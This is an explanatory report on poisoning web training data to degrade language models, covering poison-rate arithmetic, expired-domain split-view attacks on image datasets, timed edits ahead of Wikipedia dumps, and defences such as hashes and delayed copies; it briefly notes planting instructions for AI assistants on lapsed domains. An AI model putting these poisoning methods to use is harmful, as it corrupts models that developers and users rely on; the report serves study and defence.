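# Poisoning web training data to make language models worse overall

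## How web text becomes training data, and what it means to poison it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train one by running trillions of words through the network and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. Much of that text comes from public web pages. Anyone can publish a web page, so in principle anyone can put text into a future model's training data. Data poisoning means doing this deliberately to manipulate the model. Most research on poisoning language models is about attackers with a specific aim, such as planting a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase switches on. Fewer researchers have studied the cruder aim of making the model worse overall.

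The unit of prediction is the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Given the words "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, ideally with most of it on "Paris". Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The error at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and the average error over a text of N tokens is the loss:

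L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

The error at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave one tenth. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss L. A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, roughly the uncertainty of picking among ten equally likely tokens. To compare models fairly, researchers compute the same average on clean text that they kept out of training. This is called held-out loss, and a lower value means the model predicts that text better.

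The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. False or scrambled sentences change the model's parameters just as good ones do, which is why bad text can do damage.

### From web page to training set

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the one that uses web text in bulk. The text is usually collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive built from regular crawls, supplies most open text datasets. Raw pages make poor training material, so developers run them through a curation pipeline. Text extraction strips out menus, adverts and page code. Language identification finds and removes documents in unwanted languages. Quality filters, which may be simple rules or trained classifiers, discard documents that look low-quality. Deduplication removes exact and near copies. Finally, developers mix the sources,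 choosing how much of each to use in the training run.

The training data for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is public, so we can see its scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, from which the developers drew a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion. They upsampled documents according to quality, so some text appears more than once, and a poisoned page that scored well could presumably be repeated too. They then trained the models on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data, then on long documents, and finally, in post-training, on example answers and graded tasks. For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. A developer who finds bad data at the end of such a run can't easily remove its effects from the model.

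An attack can fail at any stage of this pipeline. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces whether planted text appears on web pages, enters the crawl, survives data preparation, and reappears when someone uses the finished model. The inclusion probability is the chance that a piece of text placed on the web ends up in the final training data. It depends on where the text sits and what it looks like, and it can be very low.

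### What counts as indiscriminate poisoning

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines availability poisoning as poisoning that causes "indiscriminate degradation of the ML model on all samples". For language models, indiscriminate poisoning means adding bad training data to lower a model's quality on ordinary inputs. The attacker doesn't target a particular topic or need a secret phrase. A successful attack raises the model's loss on held-out data or lowers its scores on tests of general ability.

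A backdoor, by contrast, is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and the attacker wants the model to act normally the rest of the time. Planting one false belief, such as a wrong founding date for a particular company, is what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which changes the output on a small number of chosen inputs. This attacker also wants the rest of the model left intact, since people are more likely to believe a model that is usually right. The line between targeted poisoning and general degradation isn't perfectly sharp. The taxonomy from Vassilev and colleagues also includes subpopulation attacks, which degrade a model on a whole class of inputs, and an attacker who planted enough false beliefs would at some point degrade the model generally.

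Overloading a crawler is different from poisoning training data. A crawler trap, or tarpit, serves an endless maze of generated pages to waste the crawler's time and bandwidth, and it can succeed without affecting any model. Its pages poison the training data only if the crawler's operator keeps them and they survive curation.

The term "availability attack" is ambiguous. In computer security, availability means timely and reliable access to a system. Vassilev and colleagues classify general degradation as an availability attack, but the same category includes energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker sends a finished model inputs that increase its running time and power use. A trap that ties up a crawler is also an availability attack in the ordinary security sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of data-poisoning services and crawler tarpits, however, says that the poisoning services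 target integrity. Because "availability attack" can refer to either reducing a model's quality or raising someone's server bill, "indiscriminate poisoning" is a safer name for attacks on model quality.

The NIST definition comes from the part of the taxonomy on predictive systems, such as classifiers. The part on generative models lists data poisoning as a possible availability violation, but its discussion of data poisoning gives only backdoor and targeted examples. Other work has a similar focus. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe poisoning in its simplest form as inserting a trigger. One of their measures of a successful attack is that the compromised model matches the original on clean inputs, so an indiscriminate attack would fail it. They also say that the field's terms, inherited from image classification,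 fit generative models poorly.

### The poison rate

The usual way to describe a poisoned dataset is as a mixture:

poisoned data = (1 − a) × clean + a × poison

The poison rate, a, is the share of training tokens that are poison. Some experiments count documents instead, which can give a very different number. The training loss is an average of the loss on clean text and the loss on poison, weighted by their shares of the tokens. At a = 0.01, the parameters therefore settle where the gradient from clean text, weighted by 0.99, cancels the gradient from poison, weighted by 0.01.

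An idealised case suggests that 1% poison would make a model much less than 1% worse. Suppose that a share a of documents is poison and that the model learns the mixture perfectly. It then gives every clean document at least (1 − a) times the probability that a perfect model of clean text would give. Taking logarithms, the extra loss over a whole document is at most ln(1/(1 − a)), which is about 0.01 for 1% poison. In a document of a thousand tokens, that is about 0.00001 per token, too little to measure. The loss is this small because the first few words of a document usually reveal whether it is junk, and the model can take that into account in its later predictions. Indiscriminate poisoning therefore has to do its harm through the limits of real models. Their size and training are limited, and every training step on junk is a step not used on something useful.

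The same reasoning suggests why narrower attacks need little poisoned text. If a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, the poison is 100% of the training data containing it, even if it is a millionth of the whole. A false claim about an obscure subject has nearly the same advantage. An attacker who wants to make the model worse overall has to compete with all the clean text at once.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models, one on clean data and one at a set poison rate, with everything else matched. They measured harm as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, which nearly equals the rise in loss when effects are small. They note that they used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do because they were targeting overall degradation.

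In their theory, a fully trained clean model sits at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Poison at rate a shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to a, and a small shift away from the minimum raises the loss in proportion to a². If everything is smooth, doubling the poison should therefore quadruple the harm. In their experiments, harm instead followed a power law, roughly C × aᵏ, in which k was not a whole number and both C and k changed with model size and length of training. Their proposed explanation involves heavy-tailed data, where rare examples carry much of the signal. In the simplified models they can solve exactly, k is below 2.

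An experiment at a single high poisoning rate is weak evidence about the harm at low rates, because the extrapolation depends on the exponent k. If an experiment finds clear damage at 10% poison and the realistic rate is 0.1%, the harm at the realistic rate would be 10,000 times smaller with k = 2, 100 times smaller with k = 1, and only 10 times smaller with k = 0.5.

A fixed poison rate also requires more poison tokens as datasets grow. Ettinger and colleagues released a sample mix of 150 billion tokens for experiments with little compute, and 0.1% of that is 150 million tokens. In the full mix of 6 trillion, 0.1% is 6 billion tokens, or six million pages of a thousand tokens each. Those pages must survive curation, so if one page in a hundred were included, the attacker would need to publish 600 million. Backdoors seem to be an exception, since some experiments needed only about 250 documents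 regardless of the dataset's size. It doesn't follow that a fixed number of documents would be enough to make a model worse overall, because more clean text dilutes the poison.

### Early results on small classifiers

Indiscriminate poisoning has a longer history outside language models. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how many spam and legitimate emails contain it. Their attack emails contained tens of thousands of common words. The filter's owner would correctly label these emails as spam and train on them, which would slightly raise the spam score of every ordinary word they contained. The best practical word list came from Usenet newsgroups, because it included slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. When the attacker controlled 1% of a training set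 of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The 1% figure counts messages, which understates how much of the training text was poison. Nelson and colleagues report that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together. That makes the poison rate around 86% of tokens, and at 1% of messages it would still have been roughly three quarters. Counting messages is reasonable for SpamBayes, which only checks whether a word appears in an email, but a language model learns from every token, so the share of tokens is the more relevant measure. The researchers also found a defence that caught every attack email of this kind in a preliminary test. It trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the results clearly worse.

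Four years later, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) made a classifier less accurate by adding a single data point to its training set. A support vector machine separates two classes by drawing a boundary between them, and the examples nearest the boundary largely determine where it goes. The attack starts with an image from one class mislabeled as the other. It then changes the image step by step in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error, recomputing the boundary each time. They trained the classifier on 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data, and called the second assumption generally unrealistic, though useful for finding the worst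 case.

Neural networks proved harder to poison than support vector machines, because the attacker has to anticipate the outcome of a whole new training run rather than calculate how one new point will move the solution. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treated this as a game in which the attacker first chooses poison to maximise error on clean data, and the defender then trains on the mixture. They optimised tens of thousands of poisoned images together. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data lowered a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.11 percentage points, and a larger network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 5.54 points.

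A year later, the same researchers did much better in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). They first picked a damaged model that they wanted the defender to end up with. They then built poison to cancel the changes that the clean data would make to that model's parameters, so that further training would leave the model as it was. The amounts of poison below are percentages of the clean data, so "100%" means that half of the mixture is poison and "3%" means a poison rate of 2.9%.

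| Network and images | Clean accuracy | Loss at 3% added | Loss at 10% added | Loss at 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 99.13% | 9.55 points | 20.10 points | 23.80 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.95% | 13.73 points | 16.40 points | 18.33 points |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet photographs | 66.65% | 13.22 points | 16.11 points | 20.15 points |

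They also proved that, for many classifiers, producing a given damaged model takes a minimum amount of poison, whatever the poisoned data contains. For the damaged models behind the table, the estimated minimum was about as much poison as clean data, or more. Smaller amounts still did plenty of harm, as the 3% column shows, but they didn't reach the full damage of the chosen model.

The 14-point loss from 3% poison can't be assumed to carry over to a language model, because these attackers knew the training data, the type of model and the training procedure, and tuned every poisoned image against them. Someone posting text on the web knows almost none of this about a model that doesn't exist yet. Lu and colleagues report that attacks which use only the training data are weak and often fail against deep networks, and someone poisoning web text usually has even less information.

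Images also differ from text as training material. An attacker can change a pixel by any small amount, whereas one token either replaces another or doesn't. The 2023 experiments even allowed pixel values outside the normal range, and when Lu and colleagues confined the poison to the range of the clean images, the 9.55-point loss on digits fell to 5.87. Apart from separate tests of defences, the image experiments had no curation pipeline, while web text has to get past several filters before training begins. A classifier also chooses among only a handful of labels, so a shifted boundary immediately produces wrong answers, but a language model makes predictions across a huge range of contexts, most of which the poison never touches. The classifier results establish that indiscriminate poisoning is possible in principle, but they can't be used to determine the rate at which it would work on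 a language model.

### Four questions for any attack

Whether a particular scheme could degrade a language model depends on whether the poison reaches a page or file that a developer collects, whether enough of it survives curation to make up a meaningful share of trillions of tokens, whether it harms the model, and whether anyone notices. Harm is not guaranteed, because models can learn to predict a good deal of junk without getting much worse at anything else. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning is usually detectable through ordinary performance measurements because it does so much damage. But they add that detecting it at the testing stage may be too late. With a language model, the developer may already have paid for training by then.

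## Buying expired domains that datasets still point to

People who compile image datasets for training models often publish only a list giving each image's web address and caption, because a collection of billions of images can take up several hundred terabytes and handing out copies raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites, perhaps years after the list came out.

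The websites that host a dataset's images can change after its list of addresses and captions is published. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the compiler and a later downloader can see different things at the same address. The easiest way to carry it out is to buy an expired domain that the list still points to. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, the name lapses and anyone can register it. The new owner can then serve any image at the old address. The attacker doesn't need to guess when a download will happen, because every download after the takeover will fetch the new image. However, the attacker can't edit the captions or add lines to the list.

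A swapped image also avoids much of the curation that usually keeps poisoned data out. The dataset's compiler filtered the original image, but the replacement appears at the same listed URL. Unless the downloader filters again, the inclusion probability is close to 1.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar was also selling it directly, which excluded domains held by speculators. They then calculated what share of each dataset's images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains. A 2024 revision of the paper added three datasets released in 2023, which are at the top of the table.

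| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Full downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% | not measured |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% | not measured |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% | not measured |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
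| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The three oldest datasets contain faces, mostly of celebrities, and most of the others pair images with captions. Only Falcon RefinedWeb was built to train a language model, but the method counts images, not text.

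Older datasets generally have more data on expired domains. Using July 2023 prices, Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. The estimate assumes that the attacker first buys the domains that hold the most images per dollar, so each further dollar buys control of fewer images.

Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and the researchers checked it the same day. Expired domains that accounted for 0.1% of its images could already be bought for less than $1,000 in total. The dataset's makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, long enough for some of the domains they collected first to expire before it was released.

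### Who was still downloading, and whether anyone had tried this

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged requests over the following year. In a 2023 talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said the purchases gave the team control of 0.01% of each dataset. The team never used that control, and its server answered every image request with an error message.

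The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images they controlled, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for listed images. By this standard, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Many visitors also requested the images in the same random order as the published list, so they were very likely downloading the dataset.

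The count is probably too low. It leaves out anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses and anyone who downloaded only part of a dataset. Partial downloads matter for the largest lists because people mostly use those lists as a source for smaller collections.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out the attack by searching for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. For CC-3M, where they had the original files, one domain with more than ten images fitted this pattern. It belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. A stricter comparison found two more, but in both cases the registration had lapsed temporarily and the owner had re-encoded the images.

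LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had saved the original files. The researchers compared numerical summaries of the images and found that about 183 million of the 408 million had changed within nine months of release. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none looked malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack on these two datasets before late 2022. A small attack could have escaped notice because over four million domains hosted at least one changed image.

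### The demonstrated harm was narrow

To test what an attacker could do with this access, Carlini and colleagues poisoned a copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. CLIP learns to match images with captions and can then classify an image by finding the label that fits it best.

The attacker can't write captions, so the researchers chose images by their existing captions. To make the model mistake a particular picture for an apple, for example, they found 1,000 listed images on buyable domains with "apple" in their captions and replaced them all with that picture. They did the same for ten labels, using 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each target and keeping the total price of the domains below $1,000. The attack worked for 60% of the targets. A similar attack made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe in about 90%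 of cases.

These are targeted attacks, and they are cheap because the rest of the dataset contains little about that one picture. The researchers didn't report whether the model got worse at anything else.

There is good reason to doubt that buying expired domains would have made a model worse overall. An attacker who bought every expired domain in LAION-400M could have replaced only 0.71% of the images with junk. No budget could have raised that limit at the time of the measurements, and for the three datasets from 2023 it was below 0.25%. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier findings that large networks tolerate a great deal of random mislabelling, and junk images with unrelated captions would have roughly the same effect. A carefully designed set of images might do more damage, but nobody seems to have tested one using expired domains. Controlling 0.01% of the images, which costs $60,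 is plenty to change a model's output for one picture, but probably far too little to make a model worse in general, let alone a text model.

### Checking each file against its hash

A standard defence is to check each download against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of a file. The dataset's compiler records a hash of each image when collecting it and publishes the hash beside the image's address. A downloader can then compute the hash of the file they receive and discard it if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues recommended the hash function SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

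A hash check also rejects harmless edits, because any change to an image file produces a different hash. Websites routinely resize, crop and compress their pictures, or convert them to another format. The researchers found that 2.9 million of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million available images, although the search for tampering in that dataset had found only one speculator's advertisements.

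Perceptual hashes are similar for similar images, so a resized photograph still passes the check. COYO-700M included them from the start. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes mainly protect against accidental changes.

Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes of their images, and most of the popular scripts for downloading them did not check the hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets in the table. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The three datasets from 2023 came out after the first version of the paper and still had no hashes.

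In a post announcing a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, the non-profit LAION (2024) says it computed hashes for its original five-billion-image collection in early 2023, in response to the study. Child-protection organisations later supplied fingerprints of known abuse images, and LAION compared these with its hashes to remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them.

A matching hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed. LAION's larger collection came out in 2022, months before the hashing, so any image an attacker swapped in between would have received a valid hash. The search for past abuse makes large-scale swapping unlikely, but curators of new datasets would do better to record hashes during collection.

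The paper's reviewers at a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks this protection. They added that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a secure one. The objection seems right about the attack's novelty, but the datasets are still vulnerable. As long as checking hashes means discarding more than half of the available images, many downloaders will presumably skip it.

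### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the expired-domain measurements since. In May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand issued joint guidance describing split-view poisoning as a viable threat from attackers with few resources. The guidance takes its prices from the 2023 study. The agencies advise dataset compilers to publish hashes and periodically re-download their own data, and advise users to discard any data that fails the hash check.

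People still use lists of addresses. *How do data owners say no?* (2025) examines CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion addresses and captions that had more than two million recorded downloads by July 2025. The download count doesn't show how many people went on to fetch the images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) fetched images from the related DataComp collection, and 76.1% of the addresses it tried still worked in April 2026. The failures don't show how many domains were for sale, because a website's owner can delete a picture and keep the domain. A working address also doesn't show that the original owner still controls it.

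Some checks researchers describe would miss a swapped image. *Theia* (2026), which downloaded 100,000 disaster photographs from an older list, built a downloader to catch incomplete files and error pages disguised as images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes testing whether links from a LAION dataset respond. A domain with a new owner would pass both tests. It is hard to say how much this matters for commercial models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell which current image generators rely on LAION.

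There also seems to be no public report of anyone poisoning a training set this way, though criminals do exploit lapsed domains for other purposes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) recounts how attackers re-registered the domain of a defunct analytics service and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops, whose pages still loaded code from the old address. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security firm Infoblox estimates that one group has spent over $7 million on expired domains to use for scams and malware.

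The nearest case involving AI concerns what a model reads while answering a question rather than during training. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the firm AIR Security found 36 unregistered domains still appearing in search results that AI assistants use. Someone who bought one of these domains could put instructions there for an assistant to read, though the firm offered no evidence of mass attacks.

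### Why stored text is different

Split-view poisoning works on any dataset that users must download from the original addresses, including any text dataset published that way. Common Crawl, however, saves the pages themselves, so buying a domain later doesn't change the text it has already saved. LAION's compilers took their image addresses and captions from the same archive, but whoever owns a domain still controls the images there.

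The buyer can still publish new pages and wait for the next crawl. An expired domain may have an advantage over a new one because other websites may still link to it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding propaganda sites in Common Crawl, so hostile material does get into the archive, although these sites weren't on lapsed domains. But new text, unlike a swapped image, has to get through the whole curation pipeline.

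Hashes don't protect against such pages because, as joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners points out, a web crawl has no trusted original to compare against. The guidance suggests trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. This would make an attacker pay for more websites, but it would also exclude a lot of legitimate text that appears in only one place. An attacker needs the text to be in place when the archive makes its copy, and Carlini and colleagues showed that this moment is predictable on Wikipedia.

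## Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers and automated tools usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a vandal who edits at a random moment has little chance of affecting a model's training data. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so developers usually download a dump, which is a copy of the whole encyclopedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, publishes dumps at regular intervals. A dump includes whatever text is on a page when the copying program reads it, even if an editor removes that text a minute later.

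Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning. The attacker predicts when the program copying Wikipedia will reach an article and edits the article just before then. Unlike someone who buys an expired domain, this attacker controls the page only briefly, so the attack depends on timing.

### Predicting when an article will be copied

In 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, which took nearly a day each time. Several programs ran in parallel, and each read its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia published live progress reports, so anyone could see when a dump had started. The pace was also much the same from one dump to the next. If a program reached an article six hours into one dump, it would reach it about six hours into the next:

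predicted copy time = start of this dump + (article's copy time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

The dumps don't record when each article was copied, so Carlini and colleagues estimated the times from Wikipedia's public log of edits. If a dump includes one edit to an article but not the next, the article must have been copied between the two. For many articles that leaves a gap of several days. But the programs copy the articles within a block in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap. The researchers fitted a straight line through the narrowed intervals to estimate each article's copy time. The estimate was on average 27 minutes from the farther end of the interval, so the average error was at most 27 minutes.

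The researchers then predicted copy times for the next dump. Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the times the researchers reconstructed afterwards. The predictions tended to be a little late because dumps were getting slightly faster, but an attacker could correct for this by editing earlier. After adding the two sources of error, the researchers concluded that an attacker could edit within about an hour of the true copy time on average.

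### How many edits would survive

To find out how long bad edits last, the researchers examined every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by phrases that editors commonly use when undoing a change, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but roughly 32% took more than an hour. The average was 2.5 hours because a minority of edits lasted much longer.

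An attacker has to edit an article before it is copied for the dump, but not so early that editors have time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues calculated the share of edits that would succeed if the attacker edited every article once, shifting each edit by the same amount from the time the article was predicted to be copied. They counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest time the article could have been copied and was still there at the latest possible time. Suppose a program copied an article at some point between 14:00 and 14:50. An edit at 13:50 has to last an hour to count, and an edit at 14:10 counts as a failure even though it may have been in time.

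With the best adjustment, 6.5% of edits succeeded, much lower than 32% because of the strict timing rule. The researchers chose the adjustment in hindsight, which slightly overstates the attack's success, but they also allowed only one attempt per article. An attacker who kept restoring a deleted edit could do better on a few chosen articles.

The estimate assumes that nobody stops the attacker from editing the whole encyclopedia. The English edition had 7.6 million articles in May 2026, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. Editing all of them in a day would take nearly 90 edits a second. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably keep an attacker from poisoning anything close to 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

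The reversion times come from ordinary editing, which includes honest mistakes and disagreements as well as vandalism. Gibberish is easier to recognise than a subtle error, so editors would probably remove it faster than the average reverted edit. A plausible falsehood might last longer, or editors might never notice it. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no edits themselves, so they calculated the 6.5% from past edits.

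They repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes their copy times easier to predict.

### Common Crawl has a different weakness

In an appendix to the first version of the study, Carlini and colleagues consider whether Common Crawl has a similar weakness. An attacker who publishes on an expired domain doesn't need to do so just before a crawl, because no editor will remove the text. Links from that domain can also lead the crawler to more of the attacker's pages. The researchers didn't try this, but they found that searching ten years of the archive's index for suitable domains cost only $0.84. Recently expired domains seemed the best choice, because the crawler appeared to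 give lower priority to sites that had repeatedly failed to respond.

The archive's size protects it from general poisoning. The September 2026 crawl contains 2.17 billion pages and 361.4 tebibytes of data, according to Common Crawl, so a megabyte of poison would be about 2.5 billionths of it. But curation can raise that share by discarding most of the other text. The appendix gives the example of CC-100, a multilingual dataset built from Common Crawl. A megabyte that passed its filters would make up 0.0012% of the English text but 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

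### Random order and delayed copies

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the way Wikimedia makes its dumps. One is to copy articles in random order. An attacker who doesn't know when an article will be copied has to keep the bad edit in place for the whole dump. If copying takes 24 hours and a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average, the chance that the dump includes the edit is 2.5/24, or about 10%. The researchers therefore estimated that random order would protect 89.5% of articles. The remaining 10.5% isn't comparable with the 6.5% that the attack achieves with no defence, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate.

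The other proposal is to copy each article, wait, and then apply any corrections made in the meantime. Only corrections from trusted editors would count, since otherwise an attacker could delete good text during the wait. In the reversion data, editors had undone about 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so waiting a day would leave about 10% of bad edits in the copy.

Delay seems a better defence than random order because it works even when the attacker knows the schedule. Neither would do much about errors that editors overlook, and both would protect rarely visited articles and languages with few moderators less. An attacker with many accounts could also make random order less effective by repeatedly restoring an edit.

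### How Wikimedia makes its copies in 2026

Wikimedia has since changed its dumps, though apparently not because of this attack. In January 2026 it decided to publish files from a new system, Dumps 2, and to stop making mid-month copies. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), a task on the foundation's public tracker, records the decision and gives greater stability as the reason to prefer the new files. An attacker now has 12 dumps a year to target instead of 24, but each one remains the latest copy for longer.

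The new system builds its files from a database table instead of reading articles one at a time, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. A related table, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), holds the current version of every page and is updated daily. An article's place in the old queue should therefore no longer determine when an attacker has to edit it. The timing would instead depend on the table's last update before an export. If that update captured all articles at about the same time, poisoning one article could become easier, because the attacker would need to predict only one time for the whole encyclopedia. But poisoning a large share of the articles would become harder, because the attacker would have to make all the edits within a short period.

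The old method hasn't gone away completely. Wikimedia marks the old XML dumps as deprecated on its downloads page, but a developer on the task tracker said in the January discussion that there was no plan to remove the older file containing just the articles. The documentation for Curator, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA that downloads Wikipedia dumps and converts them to plain text, also still describes the schedule of the 1st and 20th.

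Developers can also protect themselves without waiting for Wikimedia. The new exports include the history of each page, so a developer could use the latest version of each article that had stood for at least a day. This would have much the same effect as the delay that Carlini and colleagues proposed, but would require processing far more data. A simpler option is the dataset from Wikimedia Enterprise, which gives the date of each article's latest edit and a score for how likely that edit is to be reverted. A developer could hold back articles whose latest edit was very recent or likely to be reverted. However, Wikimedia Enterprise notes that most people who build training datasets convert the ordinary dumps to plain text, which removes information about who made the latest edit and when.

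### Too little text for general harm

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset behind Olmo 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. If an attacker poisoned 6.5% of those documents, the overall poison rate would be:

0.067% × 6.5% ≈ 0.0044%

That is about 44 documents in every million. This is a high estimate because it assumes that all the text in a poisoned article is poison. Replacing a whole article is obvious vandalism, so a less conspicuous attacker might add only 50 tokens to a 1,000-token article, which would make the poison rate about 0.0002%.

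If harm rose in proportion to the poisoning rate, 0.0044% poison would do about 2,300 times less harm than 10%. It would do about five million times less if harm rose with the square of the rate, and about 48 times less if harm rose with the square root. The 6.5% figure is uncertain, but a better attack wouldn't change the conclusion much, because even replacing every article would poison only 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents.

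Developers may repeat sources they trust during training, which would raise the poison rate. If Wikipedia appeared ten times and everything else once, the rate would be about ten times higher. Wikipedia also made up a much larger share of older datasets. Carlini and colleagues give its share of the Pile, an open dataset of English text, and of the data used to train BERT, an early language model from Google. The table applies the same 6.5% to each share, again treating every poisoned article as entirely poison.

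| Training data | Wikipedia's share | Poison rate if 6.5% of Wikipedia is poisoned | Poison rate if all of Wikipedia is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, each document used once | 0.067% | 0.0044% | 0.067% |
| Dolma 3, Wikipedia used ten times | 0.67% | 0.04% | 0.67% |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.10% | 1.5% |
| BERT | over 75% | about 4.9% | over 75% |

A developer would have to use Wikipedia about 23 times for Dolma 3 to reach a poison rate of 0.1%. Wikipedia would then make up about 1.5% of the training data, the same as its share of the Pile. So repetition could make the attack considerably stronger, but the poison rate would still be low unless the developer relied on Wikipedia very heavily.

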